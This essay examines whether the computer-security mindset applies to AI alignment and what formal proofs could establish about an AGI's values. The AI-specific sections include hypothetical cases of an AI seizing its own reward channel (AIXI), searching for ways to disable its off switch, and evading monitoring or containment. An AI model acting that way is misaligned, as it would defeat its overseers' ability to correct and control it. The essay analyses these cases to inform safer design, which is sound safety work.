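# The security mindset in AI alignment, and whether an AGI's values could be formally verified

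## What is being claimed about security, proof and alignment?

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with people's intentions and values. Some argue that an advanced AI has to be safe by design, because a developer who repairs failures as they appear will eventually meet one that leaves no chance of repair. This approach comes from computer security, where the "security mindset" is the habit of asking what would make a system fail and which assumptions its safety depends on. Engineers have proved theorems about hardware and software for decades, and some of these researchers hope that comparable proofs could provide assurance about an AI, perhaps even about its values.

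### Alignment, AGI and learned systems

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to act against what people intend or value, or against their norms. The people in question may be the developer, the user, a particular community or society at large. The survey also describes two ways for an AI to end up with the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the developer sets an objective that only approximates the intended one, as when a video site that wants satisfied viewers trains its recommender to maximise minutes watched. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but applies it wrongly in new situations. A developer can therefore write down a good objective and still get a system that pursues something else. So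 "the values of an AI" has to mean what the system's choices aim at, regardless of what its designers intended or what text it produces when asked about its aims.

The worry is greatest for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which here means an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Researchers do not agree on a definition. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call the term nebulous and propose measuring AI against the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they divide into ten abilities and test with methods adapted from human psychometrics. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Arguments about security and proof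 depend on whether a system can plan across many domains and find courses of action that its designers never thought of. An AI could do that without meeting every definition of AGI, so these arguments do not require the dispute to be settled.

How the system was made matters more. A programmer writing software for a cash machine types a rule that refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance. A colleague can read that rule in the source code, question it and reason about what it does in every case.

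A learned system has no such line. Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm feeds the network huge numbers of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output misses the target. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the early layers of an image-processing network may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The developers choose the data, the objective and the training procedure, but they don't write a rule for recognizing faces.

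It is possible to prove things about a trained network, because it is a precisely defined calculation whose every number is on file. But nothing in the file marks which of the numbers, if any, stand for "patient", "harm" or "permission". Commercial AI products also contain much ordinary software around the network, such as filters on inputs and outputs, web access and programs that let the model carry out multi-step plans. A proof about that surrounding code is a proof about a conventional program, even when people describe the whole product as AI.

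### What formal verification consists of

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a specification in every case the model covers. The system is the real thing, such as a program running on a chip. The model is a mathematical description of the system that leaves some features out. The specification is a precise written statement of the property the system must have. The proof is a finite chain of steps, each of which follows by a fixed rule from the axioms or from earlier steps. A small trusted program called a proof checker confirms every step. Because the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, a person or an AI can write it, and people need to trust only the checker.

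For example, *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of Software Foundations' online textbook on verified algorithms, describes a routine for sorting a list of numbers. The routine sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first number in front of the earliest number that is at least as large. A natural specification is that the routine always returns an ordered list, meaning one in which no number is larger than the one after it. Empty lists and lists of one number count as ordered, since they have no adjacent numbers to compare.

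The textbook tests one input, a list of eleven numbers, and the result is correct. The proof has to cover every list of any length, and it does so in two stages.

The first stage shows that inserting a number x into an ordered list leaves the list ordered. If the list is empty, the result contains only x, so it is ordered. If the list begins with some number h and x is no larger than h, then x goes in front, and the only new pair of neighbours, x and h, is in the right order. If x is larger than h, then h stays in front and x is inserted into the rest of the list. The rest is a shorter list, so by induction it is still ordered after the insertion. The number that now follows h is either x or the number that followed h before, and neither is smaller than h. The second stage shows that sorting produces an ordered list. Sorting an empty list gives an empty list. Sorting a longer one means inserting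 a number into a shorter list that the routine has already sorted, so the result is ordered by the first stage.

Coq, the proof checker that the textbook uses, then checks the argument written out in full. If Coq accepts it, the modelled routine returns the numbers in order for every possible list.

A routine that ignores its input and always returns an empty list also satisfies the specification, because an empty list is ordered. The proof takes one line, and Coq would accept it. The logic is sound, but the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, which its author took for granted.

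The fix is to require the output to be an ordered rearrangement of the input. University of Maryland's *Sorting*, a set of course notes, expresses the rearrangement condition by counting: every number must occur as many times in the output as in the input. The useless routine now fails on any nonempty list. But the new specification does not limit time or memory, which the textbook chapter explicitly leaves unproved, so a routine too slow to be usable would still pass. The model also differs from a real machine in putting no limit on the size of numbers.

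One way to test a specification is to prove things about it. The textbook defines "ordered" a second time, in terms of any two positions in the list instead of neighbours, and asks the reader to prove that the two definitions agree. Agreement raises confidence, though two definitions can share an omission. Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, an earlier edition of the same chapter, states that "you can't prove that you have the right specification". This hardly matters for sorting, because anyone who looks at an empty list can see what is missing. A specification of acceptable behaviour for an AGI would be far longer, and its omissions would be much harder to spot.

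### The two claims and where they come from

The term "security mindset" comes from computer security. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security technologist Bruce Schneier contrasted engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security professionals, who think about how to make them fail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, applied the idea to alignment in 2013 in *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*. The same year, MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* discussed what proof can add. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, developed the security argument in 2017 in two fictional dialogues, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. The case for proof gained a wider group of advocates in 2024, when *Towards Guaranteed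 Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposed that developers of high-risk systems should have to supply quantitative safety guarantees.

Two separate claims appear in this literature. The first is that alignment needs the security mindset and that designers must build safety in from the start. On this view, a patch, meaning a fix for one observed failure, leaves the cause in place, and a capable system may cause the same problem in another way. Developers now largely rely on the alternative, which is to test the model, have people attack it, correct the failures they find, and repeat. Those who defend this cycle need only think that failures will appear early enough and be mild enough for developers to learn from them.

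The second claim is that mathematical proof can supply the assurance that testing cannot. Its advocates differ in how much they expect from proof. MIRI's claim in 2013 was modest: "If we prove it correct, it might work." *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the security of AI systems, recommends proofs for well-defined properties of the software and infrastructure around a model, for example that an AI agent can operate only inside approved systems. It argues that such proofs remove whole classes of vulnerability at once but cannot remove every risk. Dalrymple and colleagues are more ambitious and seek guarantees about an AI's effects on the outside world. None of the three offers certainty. They disagree about how much of the argument that a system is safe, including its factual assumptions, can be proved, and how much must rest on evidence and judgement.

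A person can accept either claim without the other. An engineer may redesign a system to stop it depending on a doubtful assumption without ever writing a formal proof. A company may prove that its access controls work but handle the model's behaviour by trial and correction. So evidence that proofs about large networks are out of reach would not refute the case for careful design, and verifying ordinary software would do little by itself to show that alignment can be designed in.

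### Four meanings of "verifying an AGI's values"

"Verifying an AGI's values" can refer to at least four different proofs. Suppose a hospital puts an AGI built around a trained network in charge of its pharmacy.

One could prove a fact about the network, for example that for every patient record within certain ranges, the dose it recommends never exceeds a fixed limit. The system here is the network, the model is its arithmetic, and the specification concerns inputs and outputs. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) cites one existing method for such proofs, an algorithm called Reluplex, as promising for specific, bounded problems, but argues that the approach meets fundamental limits of scale as systems become more capable. Even if the proof succeeded completely, the hospital would learn little about values, because a network can respect the dose limit and still recommend the wrong drug.

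A far more ambitious theorem would be that the AGI's goals match a written statement of human values. Even formulating it requires two things that the dose limit does not. First, somebody must write the statement, which would have to cover the patients' health, their consent, fairness between them and whatever else people would miss if it were absent. This is a much harder form of the empty-list problem. Second, somebody must work out from the weights what the AGI's goals are, precisely enough for a proof to compare them with the statement.

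The third possibility is proof that an AGI's goals would survive self-modification. The hospital would want this because the AGI might rewrite its own code or train a successor to replace it. If each rewrite had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the goals, the chance that they survived a thousand rewrites would be about 37 per cent. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2005 mailing-list comment, which MIRI later reprinted, that proof is attractive because, provided the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. The proof would not show whether the goals were good in the first place. An AGI whose only goal was to dispense as many pills as possible could keep that goal through every rewrite, with a valid proof each time.

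Finally, the hospital could set aside the AGI's goals and ask for proof that its actions stay within safe limits. A verifier would approve each proposed order only with a proof that, according to a mathematical model of drugs and patients, the risk of serious harm is below an agreed figure. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an arrangement of this kind, using a world model instead of a model of drugs and patients. The AGI could then have any values, as long as its actions passed the check. But the world model would have to include every effect that bears on safety, because an order that causes harm through an interaction missing from the model would still pass with a valid proof.

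People who argue about "provably safe" AI often have different theorems in mind. In 2013, MIRI noted that critics accused Yudkowsky of advocating "provably friendly" AGI ("friendly" was MIRI's word for aligned). MIRI thought that if he had used the phrase, he probably meant proofs about the AGI's internal structure, which would raise confidence in it, and not proofs about its behaviour in the physical world. Anyone who claims an AGI is safe because its values are good must show that those values match human values and, if the system can alter itself, that its goals will survive the changes. Anyone who relies on limits to its actions doesn't have to show either, but must defend a model of the world in which a very capable planner will be looking for options.

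## What is the security mindset?

Schneier contrasts thinking about how to make things work with thinking about how to make them fail. Security professionals do the second, looking at a product as an attacker or a criminal would. One of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought it would be a better idea to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. The liquid works as designed in both cases, but people assume the mark shows who owns the object, when it only shows whose liquid touched it.

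In the comments on the essay, several engineers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One pointed out that a designer may want the bolt holding two expensive castings together to break before either casting does. Pat Cahalan, another commenter, agreed but said that most engineers study failures nobody intends, such as a flood that changes the soil under a building or lightning that strikes a power line, while security professionals study failures that an intelligent person causes on purpose. Cahalan added that accidents are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious misuse, so in practice it can be better to listen to the engineer.

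Schneier therefore words his contrast too broadly. Both professions think about failure, but they differ in what determines which failure happens.

### Chance and deliberate search

In the first of the two dialogues that MIRI published in 2017, Yudkowsky puts numbers on this difference. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 possible inputs, which he rounds to 10^2,400. Suppose also that 10^100 of them make the program do something its designer did not intend. That is an enormous number, but it is only one in every 10^2,300 inputs. A computer that fed the program a billion random inputs a second would take, on average, 10^2,291 seconds to reach the first bad one, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

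Random tests would never reveal this fault, and no user would stumble on it. But someone who understands the program and looks for a bad input might find one quickly, because they can work out from the code what it has to contain.

A commenter on *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, gave the realistic example of file formats that place each attachment between two copies of a random 32-byte marker. The program that reads the file finds the first copy and treats the next one as the end of the attachment. There are 2^256 possible markers, or about 10^77, so a programmer can reasonably ignore the chance that an attachment happens to contain its own marker. But if the marker is generated from the machine's identifier, the time of day and a counter, a person who knows those can predict it and write it into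 an attachment. The commenter guessed that the odds of a match might then be one in a hundred.

Another commenter there, Richard, thought that security people were claiming too much for themselves. He wrote that anyone who works on systems that run many processes at once knows that, given a few billion events, chance is more devious than any human adversary. He is right about faults that occur once in a billion events. But a few billion events will almost certainly not produce a coincidence with odds of one in 10^77, and an attacker doesn't have to rely on chance to produce one.

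Yudkowsky concludes that an adversary matters less than optimisation. A process exerts optimisation pressure when it selects for particular outcomes, which lets it reach rare states that chance would miss. A hostile hacker exerts this pressure, and a training procedure or a planning AI might too, which is why alignment researchers took up the security mindset. He also thinks it is wrong to picture security as a contest of intelligence, because if a program has no bad inputs, even the cleverest attacker can't find one.

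### Harmless failures

It is hard to know in advance which oddities a search will use. The CITP post discusses this problem using another of Schneier's stories, about an ant farm that came without ants. The box contained a card on which the buyer wrote an address, and the company then posted the ants. Schneier remarked that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone you told it to. This is a harmless failure, meaning something odd that an adversary can cause but that does no direct damage. The CITP post argues that a person with the security mindset will still find it irritating and remember it, because attackers can often combine several harmless failures into a harmful one.

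The post's main example is about automatic email. Companies that didn't want customers to reply often gave the sender as donotreply@donotreply.com. They did not control that domain, and presumably thought replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered it and began to receive the replies. Many were "bounce" messages, which mail systems send automatically when they cannot deliver an email. Some bounces contained the original emails, which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

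The companies could have avoided this in two ways. They could have thought carefully about what might arrive at that address and realised that some of it was sensitive. Or they could have decided, without working out the consequences, that sending mail to a domain they didn't control was a bad idea, and used another address. "The first way protects you if you're clever; the second way always protects you," according to the post. "Always" is too strong, since the replacement might have its own fault. But the second way doesn't require anyone to predict how bounce messages behave, and here it would have taken almost no effort. The argument is weaker when removing an oddity takes months, because most oddities never hurt anyone.

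By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky would treat a crash as serious, even though a programmer might rank it well below a theft of data. A crash proves that some part of the code doesn't behave as its designers believe, so they can no longer be sure what else it might do. He says the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole.

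When Yudkowsky posted MIRI's dialogue on the online forum LessWrong, an OpenBSD enthusiast replied, through a friend, that its description of OpenBSD was wrong. OpenBSD often crashes programs deliberately. For instance, a program can declare in advance which system functions it needs, and the system stops it at once if it tries to use any other. If an attacker's wrong guess crashes the whole system, it restarts with its core arranged in a new random order, so whatever the attacker has learned is useless. Yudkowsky's argument survives the correction, though his example doesn't, because OpenBSD's developers crash a program when it does something they didn't expect, which is the event he says they should worry about.

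### Ordinary paranoia and deep security

Yudkowsky uses the email story to divide the security mindset into two skills, a division he says is his own. The easier skill, ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks, including strange and clever ones, and blocking each of them. The harder skill, which the dialogue eventually calls deep security, is looking for mistakes in one's own assumptions and redesigning the system so that it no longer needs the doubtful ones. An ordinary paranoid who hears about donotreply.com asks how likely it is that somebody will register the domain, while someone using the harder skill notices that the design assumes the replies go nowhere and asks whether it needs that assumption.

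His main example is a computer that has to check passwords. The simplest design keeps all the usernames and passwords in a file, which is safe only if no attacker ever reads it.

An ordinary paranoid sees the danger and hides the file in a protected part of the disk. The design still assumes that nobody reads the file, which now depends on the code that guards it. That code may well contain more bugs than the rest, because it runs less often. An attacker may also find a way to read the disk that bypasses this code.

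The next idea is to encrypt the file, so that a thief gets only gibberish. But the computer has to decrypt the passwords to check them, so it must store the key somewhere. The defense now rests on the assumption that no attacker can read both the file and the key. Keeping the key in a second protected place, behind separate code, forces the attacker to steal two things. But the computer still decrypts passwords whenever someone logs in, and an attacker may be able to trick it into decrypting them for the attacker's own use.

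A one-way hash takes this ability away. It is a function that is easy to compute, but nobody has a practical way to reverse it. When a user chooses a password, the computer stores only the hash, so there is no stored password that a bug or trick could make it decrypt. At the next login, it hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who reads the file can't log in by typing the stolen hash, because the computer would hash it again and get a different value.

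The main defence no longer depends on the file staying secret. Yudkowsky would still keep people from reading the disk, in case the hash function has a hidden weakness. He would also add a salt, a random value that the computer combines with each password before hashing it. Two people with the same password then have different hashes, so a thief has to attack each hash separately.

Other assumptions are still common. In a reply to MIRI's dialogue on LessWrong, daozaich, a former computer security consultant, called the standard way of logging in to websites "absolutely horrible" even with salted hashes. The browser sends the password itself to the site over an encrypted connection. The site then holds it in memory briefly, where it can leak, and a user who falls for a fake login page gives it to the attacker.

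To remove these assumptions as well, daozaich suggested that the browser and the site should each prove that they hold the same secret, which the browser computes from the password. The password then never leaves the user's machine, and a fake site can't complete the exchange. But anyone who stole the site's copy of the secret could impersonate every user, a danger that hashing had dealt with. Daozaich therefore changed the design again so that the browser uses the password to generate a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the site the public one. The site can check a proof made with the private key but can't produce one. Removing an assumption can bring back another that an earlier design had eliminated, and a designer who considers only the newest threat may not notice. According to daozaich, the mathematics of password login is solved, but websites don't use the solution because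 web developers want to design their own login forms and the firms that certify websites want to stay in business.

### The safety-story

Comparing these designs means comparing the reasons for believing each one safe. Yudkowsky uses the term "safety-story" for the chain of reasoning and factual assumptions on which such a belief rests. He wants the chain to contain as few assumptions as possible, though he grants that two true assumptions are better than one false one. LessWrong's wiki entry *Security Mindset* adds that a person can keep finding and patching flaws in a design indefinitely without ever having a positive argument that the design is secure.

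Yudkowsky suggests writing down the safety-story, checking that it includes every factual assumption, and then asking whether you believe each one, though he says this exercise is "probably not going to work" as training. The philanthropist in the dialogue begins with "the login system works to keep out attackers", which only restates what she hopes for. "The password is too hard to guess" is little better, since "too hard" depends on what she wants. After several attempts, the speakers arrive at two statements whose truth doesn't depend on anyone's wishes: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses in total.

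Entropy measures how unpredictable a password is, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Fifty bits means 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15, equally likely passwords. A trillion guesses would cover roughly one in 1,100 of them, giving the attacker about a 0.09 per cent chance of success. The trillion figure also needs support, so Yudkowsky breaks it down into the beliefs that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, and that the attacker gives up within a month and opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so these limits allow at most about 780 billion guesses.

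Writing the story out shows that "nobody can guess the password" depends on the limit of one attempt a second, which applies only to people who use the login page. A thief who has copied the file of hashes can test guesses on another machine as fast as it allows. At a billion a second, the thief would pass a trillion guesses in 17 minutes and run through all 2^50 passwords in 13 days. For this reason, daozaich accepts about 30 bits of entropy for a password that attackers can only try online, but once the file is stolen, considers anything under 45 bits lost and is uncomfortable with anything under 80. daozaich also insists on a deliberately slow hash function for the same reason. Hashing makes the secrecy of the file much less important, but the safety-story still depends on it for users with weak passwords.

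### Why stacked defences can fail together

Adding more defences can make a doubtful safety argument seem stronger. For example, a system that requires seven keys, hidden in seven places, might seem practically unbreakable. If a thief has a 10 per cent chance of getting each key, and those chances are independent, the risk of losing all seven is 0.1^7, or one in ten million.

Yudkowsky objects that the chances are not independent. A thief who has obtained the first two keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly, without passing through any of the protective code, and can collect the other five in the same way. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that such a flaw exists and that the thief finds it. Write c for that chance, p for the chance of stealing one key by other means, and n for the number of keys. The overall risk is

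c + (1 − c) × p^n

With seven keys the risk is just over 1 per cent, about 100,000 times the first estimate. With two keys it is about 2 per cent, so the last five keys cut it roughly in half. Adding a thousand more would not bring it below 1 per cent.

The real situation may be worse, because c can grow with n. Each hiding place needs its own code, and a bug in the code that hides the fourth key could expose the disk. Schneier, who has made the general point for decades, wrote in 2016 that "complexity is the worst enemy of security," because more code and more connections between systems create more places for mistakes and make the whole harder to analyse.

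Defences can share a weakness even when they share no hardware or code. Yudkowsky imagines an amateur who invents twenty codes and applies them one after another, confident that at least one will hold. He expects an intern at the US National Security Agency to break all twenty in an afternoon. The codes share a weakness because the same person invented them all and made the same sort of mistake in each.

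Redundancy can still be useful. Responding to MIRI's dialogue, the LessWrong commenter niconiconi defended it with the example of Shamir's secret sharing, a method that splits an encryption key into pieces and gives them to different people. A thief has to obtain most or all of the pieces, and robbing one holder doesn't give access to the others' pieces. The Tor Project, which runs a network for anonymous browsing, similarly encourages volunteers to use different operating systems so that one flaw won't affect every machine, although niconiconi concedes that the machines all run the same Tor program. Yudkowsky also accepts extra layers, provided they don't make the system harder to understand. He wants them to back up a main defence that the designer expects to hold on its own, and he wouldn't accept several weak defences in its place. The two positions are close because both require the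 designer to explain why the layers won't fail together.

### How distinct and how rare is the deeper skill?

Yudkowsky believes that deep security is a different kind of thinking from ordinary paranoia and that many people may be unable to do it. He admits that the boundary is fuzzy, and he relies mostly on his own experience. He also quotes Schneier's view that cryptography and safecracking are far easier to teach than the security mindset. By 2012, Schneier was "not sure it can be taught, but it certainly can be encouraged". But Schneier means the whole mindset, including the ability to imagine attacks, which Yudkowsky considers the easier half. Schneier's opinion therefore doesn't show that there is a second, rarer talent beyond imagining attacks.

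Teachers have had some success with the easier half. Schneier describes a course at the University of Washington in which students wrote security reviews of everyday things. One student noticed that a dealership had returned her car after a service when she gave only her last name. Schneier also describes a cyberwarfare course whose instructors told students, at short notice, to write the first 100 digits of pi from memory. The instructors expected cheating and would fail anyone they caught, but they caught none of the 20 students. One had memorised the first ten digits and made up the rest, correctly betting that nobody would check. Exercises like these show that students can find an attack when a teacher asks for one, but not whether they would notice a bad assumption unprompted or redesign a system to avoid it.

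In the replies to MIRI's dialogue, John Maxwell, a programmer who had recently taken a computer security class, gave the most detailed criticism of the division between the two skills. He thought that they lay on a continuum and that it was harmful to present the higher one as something people either have or lack. He noted that his class's exam scores formed a single peak, whereas an all-or-nothing talent should produce two. This is weak evidence, because the exam may not have tested that talent, and two groups with overlapping scores can also produce a single peak.

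Maxwell's experience at work is more persuasive. At one company, an engineer used the standard command for printing text on a web page instead of the version that makes the text safe, and attackers exploited the mistake. Searching the code for the standard command would have found it. He argues that most organisations lack even ordinary paranoia, because nobody gets promoted for preventing an attack. If he is right, a shortage of rare talent explains only a small part of the insecurity Yudkowsky complains of.

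*Security Mindset* (2022), by elspood, a practitioner with more than twenty years in the field, partly supports each side. It reports that cultivating the mindset in most software engineers was difficult, but that one or two "champions" in a team greatly improved the chances of success. It also describes a client whose website had a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker enter text that other visitors' browsers will run as a program. Every year elspood reported the flaw, and the client wrote a more complicated filter to block the latest attack. The proper fix was to encode the text when displaying it, so that browsers would show it rather than run it. The filter corresponds closely to ordinary paranoia, and the encoding to deep security.

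But elspood adds that the software industry tried many wrong solutions to cross-site scripting before people understood the right one. He recommends continuing to list attacks well after the list seems useless, since one more example may supply the insight. On this account, people reach the deeper fix through a lot of ordinary paranoia and need not have a separate faculty for it. The email story is hard to classify for a similar reason. One LessWrong reader thought that failing to foresee that someone would register donotreply.com was a plain lapse of ordinary paranoia, while another answered that most things are obvious in retrospect.

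There is little research on the question. Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The Security Mindset*, interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals and found three connected aspects: monitoring for anomalies, investigating them to find security flaws, and evaluating how much those flaws matter in a wider context. These aspects develop in different ways, which gives some support to the idea that the mindset has parts. But they differ from Yudkowsky's parts, and the third is in some tension with the advice to remove harmless failures without working out whether they matter. The participants also mentioned strain on their mental health and relationships, and friction at work. All of them already identified strongly as having a security mindset, so the interviews can't show how rare it is or whether other people could acquire it.

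The evidence for two kinds of fix is much better than the evidence for two kinds of person. Most builders also don't have to invent the deeper fix, because they can look up one that already exists. In the sequel to the dialogue, MIRI's Yudkowsky allows that a smart ordinary paranoid might manage to secure a very simple Internet-connected system with the usual defences and as much off-the-shelf software as possible. He considers the deeper skill essential when a system is so new that its builders have to invent their own best practices.

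## Does the security mindset apply to AI alignment?

The security mindset applies to AI alignment only if something in or around an AI searches for the designers' mistakes as an attacker would. An advanced AI would be so new that its builders would have no established best practices, but novelty alone doesn't make a problem resemble computer security. The first suspension bridges were also new, but their builders didn't face an adversary looking for weaknesses.

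The argument that the security mindset carries over to AI alignment has four steps, none of which requires the AI to be malicious. A capable AI exerts strong optimisation pressure. Strong optimisation finds states that the designers did not foresee. Some of those states are very harmful. So the design must not rely on such states being unlikely.

### What selection does to rare events

An essay called *Optimization Amplifies* shows with random numbers how selection finds what chance would miss. Draw a number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that it exceeds 4 is about 0.003 per cent, or one in 32,000. (The essay gives 0.006 per cent, which also counts numbers below −4.) Now draw n numbers and keep the largest. If p is the chance for a single draw, the chance that the largest exceeds 4 is

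1 − (1 − p)^n

This probability is about 3 per cent with a thousand draws, 96 per cent with 100,000, and practically 100 per cent with a million. Without any tampering, choosing the largest of many draws turns an event that a tester would probably never see into one that almost always happens.

The example doesn't yet show any danger, because a number above 4 isn't harmful. Suppose someone picks the highest-scoring of a million plans, where each score is the plan's real value plus an error. If value and error vary independently, each on the same bell curve as before, the top score will be about 6.9, about half of it real value and half error, so the winning plan is both much better and much more overrated than a typical plan.

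The result is worse if a few plans exploit a fault in the scoring. Suppose the fault gives one plan in 100,000 an extra 100 points. A random choice would almost never pick one of these plans, but a million plans will include about ten of them, and one of those ten will have the highest score. So strong optimisation can produce excellent or terrible results, depending on how well the score matches real value at the extremes, where nobody has checked it.

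### Does a capable AI optimise in this way?

Optimisation can happen both during training, which searches for weights that score well on an objective, and in the trained system, which may itself search for plans that achieve a goal.

*AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in alignment, gives two examples of what a search for plans can turn up. The first involves AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI chooses whatever actions will bring it the most reward, a number it receives through an input channel. Hutter imagined that its operators would control this channel and use it to train the system. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the channel, and in doing so it would be acting as its definition requires. No real computer could run AIXI, so the example shows what a formal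 goal implies, not how trained networks behave.

In the second example, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI would do science and create art if its goal were to get better at compressing the data from its senses. Both activities help compress data, compared with doing nothing, but the AI could score far higher by building devices that encrypt endless streams of zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, and then it would compress to almost nothing. Schmidhuber had found a good way to meet the objective but apparently hadn't looked for the best one.

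Whether real systems will behave like this is much less certain. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 per cent, argued in 2023 that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. He compared this to water, which reduces its potential energy by running downhill but doesn't dig out lakebeds to reduce it further. Similarly, he wrote, a language model predicts text without trying to make the text it will see more predictable.

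A commenter on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, an online post about why a well-behaved AI might still be insecure, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. An AI that ruthlessly pursued one simple goal would break common-sense rules so often that its developers could never make it useful. A useful AI would have to learn those rules from people, and it would probably pick up some of their caution and remain unsure exactly what they wanted. Extreme states are good for only a few possible goals, so an AI unsure of its goal has reason to avoid them.

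These arguments weaken the inference from "developers trained it to score well on X" to "it will pursue X no matter what", but training still pushes the system toward whatever scores well. The arguments also apply better to a system that predicts text than to an agent that developers reward for completing long tasks, since such an agent has to search for things that work.

### Designs that don't depend on guessing

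If an AI might easily find harmful states, its designer should look for a design in which their likelihood doesn't matter. In MIRI's dialogue on ordinary paranoia, Yudkowsky recalls discussing how to measure an AGI's rate of improvement so that it wouldn't do too much thinking overnight without people involved. The other person thought such fast improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that a designer shouldn't have to guess the speed. The system should measure its own improvement and, past a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked its progress. This works whether the improvement takes a month or a millisecond, as long as the measurement and suspension work. Having a person watch the system and press a stop button works only if the AI is slower than human reactions.

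By the same reasoning, he thinks operators should list the methods an AGI may use instead of the ones it may not. If the hospital pharmacy described earlier gave its AGI a list of forbidden methods, the AGI could still use any method that nobody had thought of. With a list of approved methods, it would have to wait for approval before using a new one, so a failure to anticipate a method would cause a delay instead of an accident.

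The list still has to describe methods precisely enough for the system to tell whether a new plan falls under one of them. "Order medicines from licensed suppliers", for example, covers millions of possible orders, some of them harmful. The person who approves a method has to understand it, which gets harder as the AI gets more capable. Waiting for approvals will also slow the hospital down. The design assumes that whoever approves the methods has good judgement, though it no longer assumes that its author foresaw every danger. Yudkowsky accepts that such a system might still fail through some other mistake, but he considers this better than a system that does harm while working as intended.

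Yudkowsky's most general rule is that an AGI should never run a search that will hurt people if it finds something. Imagine an AI that looks for ways to disable its off switch, running on a computer whose designers believe they have blocked every way to do so. If they are right, the search finds nothing. But they are still using computing power to look for their own oversights, and they are safe only if there are none. Yudkowsky would remove the search rather than try to guard against its results, much as hashing a password removes the computer's ability to decrypt it.

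Arbital turns the rule into a question, the Omni Test: would this AI hurt us if it knew everything and could do anything? If so, only its lack of ability protects us, and the designers have built the wrong AI. The article compares this with NASA's approach to software. If engineers found that a space probe's operating system would crash when seven planets lined up exactly, they would fix the fault even though they didn't expect that to happen during the mission.

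The Omni Test can expose a bad design, but it doesn't show how to build a good one, and few people could be sure of passing it themselves. Engineers can find the line that crashes by reading the probe's code, but the developers of a learned system can't inspect it to find out which searches it would run if it were more powerful.

A commenter on the Arbital article argued that praising the security mindset implies a judgement about whether the extra work is worthwhile. Many approaches to controlling AI have faults that would rule them out immediately, such as making the AI a hundred times as expensive to run. Others have faults that only a very strong optimiser would expose. Researchers who work on the second kind have less time for the first, so guarding against one kind of failure makes the other more likely. The commenter would first look for approaches that might work at all and then become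 more conservative, and guessed that this would also have been right in the early days of cryptography. This objection is about the order of the work, and it is a good one if there will be time for the second stage.

### Avoiding an adversary altogether

Computer security assumes there is an attacker. According to the Arbital article, that approach is hopeless against an AI far more capable than people. The article illustrates the difficulty with a machine that performs a dangerous action only if given the right password. Its builder proves mathematically that the program never acts without the password and only ever replies "Yep" or "Nope". He then puts the machine in a fortress, behind a door with twelve locks.

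A cryptographer can probably still get the password. The program compares each guess with the true password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to reject. With enough guesses, the attacker can measure this difference and work out the password character by character. The builder's proof was correct, but it covered only the program's replies, not how long they took.

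Experts know about timing attacks because other people found them. Against human attackers, defenders can draw on a large profession that has spent decades trying to break its own systems. Nobody has comparable experience with an attacker that thinks much better than people do, so a defender couldn't know which channel the proof had left out. The article therefore adds a rule with no close equivalent in computer security, which is never to face such an adversary. According to Arbital, the main protection should be that the AI doesn't want to harm anyone. A bunker or a monitoring system might be a sensible backup, but the plan must not depend on outwitting the AI.

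The main purpose of the security mindset is then to choose a design that won't become an adversary, and restraining an adversary is secondary. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* illustrates why restraint might fail. If prison staff start watching one office block, they can reward good work there and punish plotting. The work improves, but prisoners who were planning a tunnel can move the plan to the next block. Likewise, researchers who come to understand part of a network may get better behaviour from that part without knowing whether the rest is safe. The example assumes that the prisoners already want to escape, though. If the AI has no such aim, partial understanding is useful without this drawback.

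A commenter on the Arbital article thought it conflated two worries. In the first, developers optimise a system for X and regret getting X, as Hutter's imagined operators would with reward. In the second, they optimise for X and get a system that pursues something else. The commenter found it reasonable to assume that a powerful maximiser will maximise very well, but much more speculative to assume that ordinary training might produce a hostile superintelligence. The commenter also thought the article hadn't shown why the second worry resembled a security problem.

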